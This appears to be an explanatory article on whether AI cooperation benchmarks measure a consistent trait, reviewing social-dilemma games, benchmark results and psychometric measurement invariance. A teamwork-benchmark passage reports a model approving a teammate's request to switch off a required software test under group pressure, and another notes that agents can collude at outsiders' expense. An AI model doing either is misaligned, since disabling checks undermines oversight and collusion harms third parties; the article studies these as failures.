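# Testing whether AI cooperation benchmarks measure the same construct across contexts

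## Social dilemmas, benchmark scores and the trait they are taken to show

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Psychologists and economists have used simple games of this kind since the 1950s to study cooperation between people. More recently, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) based on these games usually produce a cooperation rate, the share of a model's choices that the benchmark's designers code as cooperative. Readers often treat that rate as a measure of a stable property of the model, its "cooperativeness". Whether this is justified is a measurement question that psychologists have long faced with personality tests.

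### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows what the other will do. A common version pays the following points, with player A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A scores 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A scores 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation because it gives A more points in both cases. The same reasoning applies to B, so two players who each maximise their own points score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had cooperated.

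This argument applies to a single meeting. If the same players meet for many rounds, each can reward cooperation and punish defection later on. One such strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. But if both players know which round is the last, defection dominates in that round. A player who expects this has no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

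The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of four players might hold 10 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot, which returns half a token to every player for each token contributed. The group receives two tokens for every one contributed, but the contributor gets back only half a token. In a common-pool resource game, the players take from a shared stock. In one version, the stock holds 100 units and each player may harvest up to 50, but if the total harvest passes 70, the stock collapses and everyone gets nothing.

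*Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour* describes a version of the trust game in which both players start with 50 points. The first player decides whether to send all 50 to the second. If the first player does, the experimenter triples the transfer to 150, and the second player decides how much of it to return.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a recipient who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the recipient may reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything.

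The dictator game is not strictly a social dilemma, because each point given away is lost to the giver and adds nothing to the pair's total. Researchers disagree about how to classify it. *Cooperative phenotype* includes it among the games that measure cooperation and prosociality, while Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, places it under fairness.

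### How a language model plays

Affonso's benchmark, a large recent example, tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Each text prompt gives the rules, including payoffs and number of rounds, then the history of moves so far, and ends with a request for a choice. Neutral letters such as J and F stand for cooperation and defection. The software redraws the pair of letters for every trial and shuffles the order of the options in every round, so that a bias toward J, or toward whichever option comes first, is not mistaken for cooperation. It then extracts the chosen letter from the reply, calculates the points and adds the round to the history in the next prompt.

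Language models generate text by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce different choices, and experimenters repeat the game to account for this. Affonso ran five trials of each pairing for sixteen mostly cheaper models and one trial for nine expensive ones. Opponents for both groups included fixed programs such as tit-for-tat or "always defect", but only the sixteen also played against other models.

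The cooperation rates, averaged over ten games and all opponents, ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso treats these rates as evidence of a "cooperative disposition", one part of what the paper calls a model's strategic personality.

### From a score to a trait

The 71.5% figure is a score, a number computed from recorded choices. Cooperativeness is a construct, the unobserved property that the test's designers want to measure. A latent trait is a respondent's position on that construct, which statisticians write as θ (theta) and estimate from several items. An item is a single scored question, scenario or game decision. A score can change while θ stays the same, for instance when the opponents become less cooperative.

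Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) argue in *Economic Games* that a choice in a game expresses a preference, and that this preference is itself the construct. On their account, interpreting a transfer of money does not require inferring an underlying trait, as interpreting answers to a self-esteem questionnaire does. This position is coherent, but it only supports claims about which outcomes a model prefers in that game, and most people who consult a cooperation benchmark want to know about other situations.

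The latent-trait reading does not require that a model have a mind. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes measuring dispositions in AI systems and requires only that the systems show statistically detectable regularities across controlled contexts. This condition is weaker than requiring experience or intention, but results from a single game played in a single way cannot show regularities across contexts.

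A model that cooperated in 70% of trials can be called cooperative only if several conditions hold. The option coded as cooperative must in fact be the cooperative one, and the model must have responded to the payoffs rather than to an accident of the prompt. There must also be enough trials. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from 72 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.8% to 79.3%. Finally, the games must be a fair sample of the situations in which the model will later be called cooperative.

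Finally, the conditions of the test must not have produced the score. The Opus score, for example, depended on how often the model's partners cooperated. Affonso also reports that the model cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected. Partners had cooperated in 469 of the 648 preceding rounds, or 72%. Weighting the two rates by how often partners cooperated and defected gives about 68% for rounds two to ten. Since the model always cooperated in round one, its overall rate comes to just under 72%, which matches the published score.

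Even if the model's responses stay fixed, its overall cooperation rate changes with its partners. The same arithmetic gives about 54% with partners who cooperate half the time and 22% with partners who cooperate a tenth of the time. A good part of the 71.5% therefore reflects the partners' behavior. The calculation simplifies by assuming that only the last move matters, but this conclusion does not depend on the exact values.

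A second benchmark shows that a model can look cooperative in one paper and uncooperative in another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In the baseline condition, where the players met only once, the modern models almost always defected, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the defectors, although it had cooperated at a rate of 69.0% in Affonso's mostly ten-round games.

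The two tests differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot establish which difference explains their different results. Within CoopEval, however, repetition alone had a large effect. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 when players met once to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly.

None of this rules out a trait. A generous person will also keep the money if told to maximise earnings, and a context can lower every model's cooperation rate without changing how the models rank. But a test on which nearly everyone scores zero cannot show that ranking. Comparing scores from two contexts also requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with equal θ have the same distribution of scores in both.

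### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has names for the ways in which such an inference can go right or wrong.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. If a model contributes 6 tokens on average in a public goods game today and 2 in the identical game tomorrow, the test is unreliable for that model. Tests are not reliable for all language models, and reliability depends heavily on the behaviour tested. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that behaviour on an implicit-bias task recurred almost perfectly from one session to the next, honesty recurred in part, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, did not recur at all. Where a benchmark uses free conversation instead of lettered options, reliability also includes agreement between the judges who decide whether a reply was cooperative. Caban (2026)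 points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that judges can agree perfectly about a distorted input, in which case the measurement is highly reliable but measures the wrong thing.

Validity concerns whether the score supports the interpretation that people put on it. It has several parts:

- *Content validity* means that the items cover the whole construct. A benchmark made up only of prisoner's dilemmas contains nothing about restraint in using a shared resource, or about returning money to someone who took a risk.
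- *Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same construct agree. Models that contribute more to a public good should also take less from a common pool.
- *Discriminant validity* means that the score does not merely track something else. A cooperation rate that rises and falls with a model's skill at reading payoff tables is partly a comprehension test.
- *Predictive validity* means that the score forecasts later behaviour outside the test, such as whether an AI agent shares scarce computing time with other agents in a working team.

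*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that several indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement counts as evidence only alongside an explanation of why they measure the intended property. For example, if ten cooperation games are all presented as short texts with two lettered options, their scores may agree because of that shared format rather than because they all measure cooperation.

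The same finding can also count for or against a test, depending on how one defines the construct. Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates did not demand less for themselves in bargaining games, and interprets this as showing that cooperation and bargaining aggressiveness are separate dimensions. On that reading, the finding is discriminant evidence. Someone who expects a cooperative negotiator to demand less will see a failure of convergence.

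There is no agreed gold standard for cooperativeness in language models that could settle such disputes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out comparison with a validated standard because none exists for the properties it examines either.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed benchmarks to see how often their makers check any of this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

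Of the 445, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4%, though even an argument that the tasks resembled real ones could count. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark of a similar phenomenon, the minimum needed to show convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

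The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement after correction for chance averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The review also covers benchmarks of model capabilities in general, not cooperation games specifically. Still, cooperation benchmarks come from the same field, and its practices give little reason to assume that someone has already checked whether the scores reflect the trait they are taken to show.

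### Three candidate answers

If a cooperation rate is not self-explanatory, there are broadly three things that it might reflect.

Benchmark scores may reflect a general trait. Research on people has proposed such a trait, the "cooperative phenotype", in which people who give in one game tend to give in others. *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* draws on earlier studies in which dictator, trust, public goods, common-resource and other games grouped statistically into a "cooperation factor". If language models have such a trait, their ranking should stay the same when the game, wording or partner changes, even if the average cooperation rate shifts, and a single number per model would be a fair summary. Human data cannot establish this for models, because their dispositions have a different origin.

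Another possibility is that the trait is a stable pattern of responses to circumstances. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) interprets the behaviour of language-model agents through Whole Trait Theory, which holds that personality is generally stable but that goals and situational cues activate it differently from moment to moment. On this view, the model has a consistent policy, but its cooperation rate omits information about that policy. In Affonso's data, GPT-4.1 Mini and Ministral 14B faced the same range of opponents and had nearly identical cooperation rates, 38.5% and 37.5%. Yet GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated in 62.9% of rounds after its partner cooperated and 5.6% after its partner defected, while Ministral cooperated in 48.3% and 24.1%. Someone choosing between the two models would need only these conditional rates.

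The remaining possibility is that the behaviour is specific to each test. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) takes roughly this view of model "personalities", arguing that their apparent consistency may come from a tendency to answer in one direction regardless of an item's content. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) draw a related lesson from experiments on social behaviour, where small changes to a prompt often undo an impressive result. If cooperation scores are like this, the cooperation rate on one benchmark is almost no guide to the rate on another.

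A response pattern and a test-specific habit can look alike because both can make a model's cooperation rate vary between benchmarks. To tell them apart, one has to check what changes the rate and whether it has the same effect when repeated. A model that stops cooperating after a betrayal is responding to something that matters in a social dilemma, unlike a model that cooperates less when the options are labelled Q and X instead of J and F. Changes in wording are harder to classify, because a story about diplomats and a story about friends can have the same payoffs but give a sensible player different reasons to trust.

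## What different benchmarks count as cooperation

Two benchmarks can measure the same trait only if their designers mean the same thing by "cooperation". Researchers use the word in at least four senses:

- *Sacrifice.* A player cooperates by paying a cost so that others benefit.
- *Labelled action.* A player cooperates by choosing the option that the designers coded as cooperative, as in the rates that Affonso reports.
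- *Joint outcome.* Players cooperate when their combined payoff comes close to the highest that the game allows.
- *Teamwork.* A player cooperates by helping a group to complete a shared task well.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same choice counts as cooperation whether cooperation is defined by sacrifice, labelled action or joint outcome, so a designer who has only this game in mind never has to choose among the definitions. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use in CoopEval, a player who switches from defection to cooperation loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. The switch is a sacrifice, the designers code it as cooperative, and it raises the pair's total by 1.

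In a weakest-link game, the group's result depends on the member who makes the least effort. Suppose four players each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Every player receives 20 points for each unit of the lowest effort in the group and loses 10 points for each unit of their own effort. If all four choose 7, each earns 140 − 70 = 70 points. A player who drops to 6 while the others stay at 7 earns 120 − 60 = 60. High effort by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing their choice alone. A player who expects high effort from the others therefore sacrifices nothing by matching it.

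If the other three choose 1, a player who also chooses 1 earns 10 points, as they do. If that player chooses 7 instead, they earn 20 − 70 = −50 while the others still earn 10 each, so the group's total falls from 40 points to −20. A benchmark that codes high effort as cooperative would still give this player the highest score, even though effort in this game mostly reflects what a player expects the others to do.

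CoopEval includes a close relative of this game, the stag hunt, as a check on its main results. Two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who fears that the other will not turn up is safer hunting a hare. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated in CoopEval's one-shot dilemmas, where cooperating lowers a player's own score. In the stag hunt, however, it was one of two models that regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium of both hunting the stag. It averaged 3.3 points, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 4.3 and full coordination earns 5.

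### CoopEval: cooperation among self-interested players

The four dilemmas in CoopEval differ in how much reasoning it takes to see that defecting is in a player's interest. In the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, one comparison of payoffs is enough. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest more money while the second decides whether to share the proceeds. The first player has a reason to invest less only after working out that the second will keep everything.

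In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives the lower number minus 2. The pair does best when both name 5, but a player who names 4 against a 5 gets 6 points instead of 5. Players have the same incentive to go from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2.

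The prompt lists the payoffs, gives the actions neutral labels, and instructs each model to maximise its own total. The model then assigns a probability to each action, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues compared the plain games, in which recent models almost always defected, with versions that add mechanisms, which are rule changes that can make cooperation in a player's own interest. They tested four families of mechanisms, one of which, reputation, had two versions. The scores below are average payoffs, scaled from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

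| Mechanism | How it changes the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 |
| Extended reputation | Partners change each round; players see a partner's recent record and the records of that partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Simple reputation | Partners change each round; players see only a partner's own recent record | 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same players continue, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 0.59 |
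| Mediation | Players may delegate their choice to a mediator whose plan is public | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 |

Averaged over all players, these scores measure the joint outcome, but a single model's score measures only what that model earned. A higher individual score therefore doesn't mean that a model cooperated more. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated most but scored lowest, at −0.13, because its partners exploited it. GPT-5.2 almost always defected and scored highest, at 0.14.

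The mechanisms give players a reason to cooperate even if they care only about their own score. For example, a repeated game with an 80% chance of continuing after each round lasts five rounds on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate can therefore expect 2 × 5 = 10 points each. A player who defects from the start against a partner who never forgives can expect only 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 points, because the partner defects in every round after the first.

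A contract can go further and remove the dilemma altogether. Each model in CoopEval proposes a contract, the players vote on the proposals, and the winner takes effect if everyone accepts it. Suppose that the players agree that anyone who cooperates may collect 2 points from the other. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma then become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
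| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, A earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. Cooperation now strictly dominates defection, which is the reverse of the original game. To reach the cooperative outcome, a model needs the strategic skills to recognise a useful contract, accept it and read the new payoffs correctly. A generous model would cooperate too, so we can't tell from a model's choice under the contract whether it is generous or self-interested.

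The results fit this reading. GPT-4o, which cooperated most often without a mechanism, scored lowest both with a mediator (0.24) and with contracts (0.45). Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o correctly identified the dominant action but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Some of its cooperation in the one-shot games may therefore have been random too, although choosing between actions with equal probability cannot explain why it contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

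Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their decisions. Under the mechanisms, the most common were the model's own payoff and equilibrium play. A model's written reasons may not be what determined its choice, but a separate simulation also linked cooperation to payoff. It gradually increased the share of whichever models earned most. Cooperation spread under contracts because it was profitable, and the average score rose to 0.999. Without any mechanism, the average score fell to 0.02.

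A model may still show generosity in the contract terms it accepts. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had kept their money. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, but its average has a standard error of 0.62, so this result is weak evidence that Claude is disposed to be generous. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation yields without transfers. An individual score above the full-cooperation level cannot mean "more than fully cooperative", because the surplus comes from other players.

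In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde uses "cooperation" to mean mutually beneficial outcomes within the game and describes the mechanisms as "morality-agnostic". Tewolde adds that agents can benefit one another by colluding at the expense of outsiders, so more cooperation in this sense is not always safer.

### M3-Bench: one label over many games

Cooperation is harder to define when a benchmark covers more kinds of game. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, ranging from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma to auctions and poker. The behaviour it records depends on the game, and includes the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma, the size of the offer in the ultimatum game, and how often a player bluffs in poker.

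In the volunteer's dilemma, one of the 24 games, it is sensible to label volunteering as cooperation, but more volunteering can lower the group's total. Five players each receive 8 points if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses 3. With exactly one volunteer, the group earns 5 + (4 × 8) = 37 points. If all five volunteer, it earns only 25, so a volunteering rate of 100% gives the group almost a third less than the possible total. In M3-Bench's auction, by contrast, bidders can agree to keep prices low, and those who honour the agreement cooperate with one another at the seller's expense.

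Xie and colleagues also evaluate more than actions, using another language model to judge the reasons players give for their moves and the messages they send. In the games with hidden information, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ranked first for its reasoning, with 94.0 out of 100, and last for its messages, with 58.0. Its score for actions was 78.2. Someone using the benchmark to find a good partner must decide which of these scores matters.

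In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which both players knew would be the last. The judge's rating of self-interest in Kimi's reasoning rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. A model that defected once by accident in round four and then restored cooperation would have the same 90% cooperation rate.

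This is a single episode, chosen as an illustration, and Xie and colleagues caution that stated reasons may not reveal what produced a move. They also reject a psychometric reading of their results. They use headings from personality psychology to sort the evidence for convenience, and do not claim to have measured human-like traits. They also do not treat a higher score as always better. Interpreting M3-Bench's averages as measures of how cooperative a model is therefore goes beyond what they claim.

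### Teamwork can require refusal

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) treats refusing to go along with the group as sometimes part of good teamwork. Its 240 tasks cover eight dimensions of teamwork, such as sharing information, taking initiative and resisting unsafe pressure. Each model first attempts a task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves alone count towards its score. The model then works in a team where a scripted member creates a problem, for instance by withholding a fact or proposing a dangerous shortcut.

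In an extension of one software task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked and in 43% to 48% when four or more supported the request. Wu and colleagues record this as an increase in failures, but a benchmark that counted agreement with teammates would record it as an increase in cooperation.

Teamwork also depends on noticing that somebody needs help, which matrix games do not test because the prompt sets out the choice. In the tasks on taking initiative, models had noticed the need in only 12% of 872 failed runs, so most of these failures give no sign of unwillingness to help. A high teamwork score is also at least partly evidence of competence, because the overall score correlates at 0.92 with a general index of model capability, even though it excludes tasks that the model cannot solve alone.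 Capability does not fully explain the score, since Gemini 4 Argon scored 11 points above Claude Fable 5.1, which has almost the same capability.

The negotiation tasks put two definitions of cooperation in conflict. Wu and colleagues tell the model to seek the highest combined value, and a scripted teammate then pushes for a worse deal and threatens to leave. In one task about sharing camping supplies, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points, and then gave in to one worth 37. The benchmark gives full credit for meeting all the task's criteria, including reaching the best deal, half credit for holding firm without meeting them all, and none for giving in.

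By this rule the leading models did badly, with full success in only 14% of runs. Yet their deals still captured 95% of the best joint value on average. Wu and colleagues therefore scored the same negotiations again by joint points, counting a run without a valid agreement as zero:

| Model | Score that rewards firmness | Share of best joint points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 53.2 | 67.4% |
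| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.9 | 94.8% |

Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked first of 18 models by the original scoring rule and last by joint points. GPT-6.1 Sol moved from ninth to first.

Across all 18 models, the two rankings correlate at −0.41. Both rankings use the same responses, so this reversal comes entirely from the definition of success. It hardly affects the overall leaderboard, where negotiation is one of eight dimensions, but it would matter a lot to someone choosing a model to negotiate.

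### Equal scores from different behaviour

Even when the definition of cooperation is fixed, equal scores can come from players who behave differently. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network. In one version, 625 players on a grid each played against four neighbours. The researchers replaced every player with a copy of a language model and kept the payoffs and the network the same. They tested nine models and studied Llama 4 in detail because its cooperation level was closest to the human one.

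As a group, the copies behaved somewhat like people. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. It averaged 29% on the grid, compared with 37% for the human players. This loose match is partly due to choosing the best of nine models.

The people and the copies differed much more in how widely individual cooperation rates varied than in their averages. The standard deviation was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the copies. A group average of about 30% can come from players who all cooperate 30% of the time, or from a mixture of reliable cooperators and habitual defectors. The copies were closer to the first case.

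On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the researchers compared the human and Llama 4 groups with a statistical baseline. Every player in the baseline cooperated at random with the same probability, set to the human average. The baseline's spread of individual cooperation rates was closer to the human spread than Llama 4's was.

The copies also responded to their neighbours differently from people. On the grid, after a player had cooperated, the models' probability of cooperating again differed from the human probability by an average of 39 percentage points. After a defection, having more cooperative neighbours shifted the models' probability of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random reduced some of these gaps but did not close them. A similar cooperation rate is therefore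 a poor guide to what either group would do if its neighbours changed.

### Why the definition has to come first

There is good reason to have several definitions, because each suits a different use. The designer of an online marketplace cannot control the goals of every company's agents and mainly needs to know whether the rules lead to good joint outcomes, so CoopEval is suitable. A hospital choosing an AI teammate needs to know whether it will refuse a dangerous request. Someone worried about how a model will act when no contract binds it and no partner can retaliate needs a test of sacrifice. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues similarly accept that group averages may be good enough for a forecast under familiar conditions but cannot explain how individuals respond to incentives.

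This defence justifies building different benchmarks, but not assuming that a score on one applies to another just because both use the word "cooperation". A model's success with contracts is poor evidence that it will make sacrifices, and its willingness to make sacrifices is poor evidence that it will notice a struggling colleague.

The choice of definition also determines what a test of measurement invariance would find. Such a test compares respondents with equal θ, so researchers must first define θ. Suppose two equally generous models take CoopEval and only one understands contracts. The gap between their scores is bias in the benchmark if θ is generosity, but a real difference that the benchmark should detect if θ is skill at reaching mutual gains.

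Researchers therefore have to define cooperation, and decide which behaviour counts as cooperative in each game, before they look at the scores. Otherwise no result could count against the claim that a common trait exists, because they could accept any agreement between benchmarks as evidence for the trait and explain away any disagreement as a difference in constructs.

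## Measurement invariance and what it allows one to compare

Once researchers have decided what they mean by cooperation, they can ask whether a test measures it in the same way in every context. A context is anything about a test that can vary while the construct is supposed to stay the same, such as the game, wording, language, stakes or partner. Psychometricians write the condition, measurement invariance, as

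f(x | θ, context) = f(x | θ)

where x is a score, f is its probability distribution and the vertical bar means "given". Once θ is known, the context adds no information about the score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take this definition from a 1993 paper by Meredith and treat it as a necessary condition for comparing measurements between populations.

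In their review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress that invariance makes scores comparable but not necessarily equal, since respondents can still differ in θ.

It is hard to check a whole distribution, so researchers usually assume a straight-line relationship between trait and score:

x = τ + λθ + ε

The intercept τ is the score expected at θ = 0. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises for each unit of θ. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the score, including chance, and averages zero. Researchers can check invariance by testing whether τ, λ and the spread of ε are the same in every context.

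### Two models in three contexts

Suppose model P has θ = 0.5 and model Q has θ = 1, so Q is more cooperative. Both play in three invented contexts, and we ignore ε.

| Context | τ | λ | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Q's cooperation rate is 0.2 higher than P's in both A and B. But if one research team tests P in B and another tests Q in A, P appears more cooperative, at 0.8 to Q's 0.6. Both teams have recorded their model's choices correctly. The mistake is in comparing the two results, as a reader does when comparing cooperation rates from two benchmarks.

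In C the loading is negative, so a more cooperative model scores lower, and P scores higher than Q although both took the same test. A coding mistake could cause this. So could a game such as the M3-Bench auction, if the designers code price-fixing among bidders as cooperation while θ stands for concern for everyone affected. Subtracting 0.4 from every score in B makes B agree with A, but adding or subtracting a constant cannot correct C.

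Anyone who knew τ and λ could recover the trait from the score, since θ = (x − τ)/λ. For P in context B this gives (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5, the correct value. In practice researchers don't know τ, λ or θ and have to estimate them from how scores on several items vary together.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal in every context | What one may then compare |
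|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly θ varies with other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average θ |
| Strict | Also the spread of the residuals | Average θ, measured with equal error |

Configural invariance requires the same measurement model to fit acceptably in each context and each item to have a reasonable loading. Leitgöb and colleagues mention 0.3 to 0.4 on a standardised scale as a minimum. This check can miss the reversal in context C. The direction of a statistical factor is arbitrary, so if every item in C had a negative loading, the software could reverse the scale and report positive loadings. The reversal becomes visible only when the same AI models are tested in both A and C, because those that score high in A then score low in C.

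Contexts A and B have metric invariance because one unit of θ corresponds to 0.4 points in both. A researcher can therefore test whether cooperativeness rises as steeply with model size in A as in B. Comparing the models' average cooperativeness between the two contexts requires scalar invariance, which does not hold here because the intercepts differ by 0.4.

Few researchers test for strict invariance because, as Leitgöb and colleagues explain, it doesn't directly affect whether average θ is comparable. Raw cooperation rates would usually fail the test anyway, because how much they vary by chance depends on the rate itself. Over 50 independent trials, the standard deviation is 7 percentage points for a model that cooperates half the time, but only 3 points for one that cooperates 95% of the time.

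These levels concern groups, but most people use benchmarks to compare individual models. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) proves that scalar invariance is not enough for this, because two respondents from different groups can have the same total score but different expected values of θ. The difference depends on the groups' average θ and on ω (omega), the share of the variation in total scores that the trait accounts for.

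Suppose one developer's models average 0.5 units higher in θ than another's, and ω is 0.7 for both. If a model from each developer gets the same total score, the first model's expected θ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15 higher by Sočan's formula. An unreliable score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a model's θ lies between its score and the average for that developer's models. With ω at 0.95, the gap shrinks to 0.025. Few people would accept a leaderboard that adjusted scores by developer, so the practical solution is a more reliable test. Extra trials of the same game help only up to a point, because they reduce random error but not the effects of that game's peculiarities.

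### How researchers test for invariance

Each level adds constraints to the previous model. Constraints cannot improve the model's fit to the data, so researchers measure how much worse the fit becomes. The traditional measure is the chi-square statistic (χ²), which grows as the model's predictions depart from the observed averages and correlations. If χ² rises by more than chance would explain, researchers reject the new constraints.

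*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which introduced a questionnaire on how threatening people find AI, illustrates the procedure. Requiring equal loadings raised χ² by 26.2 for 16 constraints. An increase that large would occur by chance 5.2% of the time (p = 0.052), so the researchers accepted metric invariance. Requiring equal intercepts as well raised χ² by a further 32.6 for 16 constraints (p = 0.008), so they rejected full scalar invariance. When they let one item's intercept differ between groups, the increase fell to 21.3 for 14 constraints (p = 0.094), and they continued with this version.

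The first of those decisions was very close. For a given amount of misfit, χ² grows in proportion to sample size, so about 1% more respondents would have pushed p below 0.05. With a large enough sample, a trivial difference in loadings leads to rejection.

Many researchers therefore use indices that depend less on sample size. The most common is the comparative fit index:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of a baseline in which no items are related)

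The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model. The best possible CFI is 1. If the baseline's χ² exceeds its df by 1,000 and the metric model's χ² exceeds its df by 40, the metric model has a CFI of 0.96. If the scalar model's χ² exceeds its df by 55, its CFI is 0.945, a drop of 0.015.

Whether that drop is too large depends on a convention. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) follows a widely used rule for samples above 300, which counts a fall of 0.010 in CFI as a violation if RMSEA, an index of misfit per degree of freedom, also rises by 0.015. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses the same two limits and adds a third index, but notes that there is no consensus on which indices or values are best. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*,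 Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that violated invariance and proposed a limit of 0.002 for CFI. A fall of 0.005 would exceed their limit but be acceptable under the 0.010 rule.

*Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews research showing that the common limits do not carry over well to new situations. According to *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data*, limits derived from continuous data often work poorly with ordered categories. This problem is severe for cooperation benchmarks because many of their items have only two outcomes.

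The choice of index may also affect what researchers report. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, surveyed published invariance tests and found that studies using the alternative indices reported higher levels of invariance. Lenient cutoffs could explain this, but so could other differences between the studies. As a precaution, researchers can find out in advance what a test could detect. Before testing for invariance, *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* simulated 100 datasets for each combination of group size and violation, and checked how well each proposed cutoff distinguished invariant from non-invariant data.

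### Partial invariance

When one or two items fail, researchers can let those items differ between groups and keep the rest equal. This is called partial invariance, which Putnick and Bornstein found in about a third of tests. Leitgöb and colleagues trace the usual minimum, two items with equal loadings and intercepts, to proposals from 1989 and 1998. Results from later simulations differ on whether two are enough.

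Some items must stay equal across groups because otherwise the trait and the intercepts cannot be separated. Suppose a family of models averages 0.8 on an item with a loading of 0.4. An intercept of 0.6 and an average θ of 0.5 would produce this score, but so would an intercept of 0.4 and an average θ of 1. If every intercept may vary, both explanations fit the data equally well. At least one item must work identically in both groups to serve as an anchor, as Zheng (2026) explains in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*. Zheng applied this method to four survey questions on child-rearing, on which Black Americans score as more authoritarian than White Americans. Allowing some items to work differently narrowed the gap but did not remove it.

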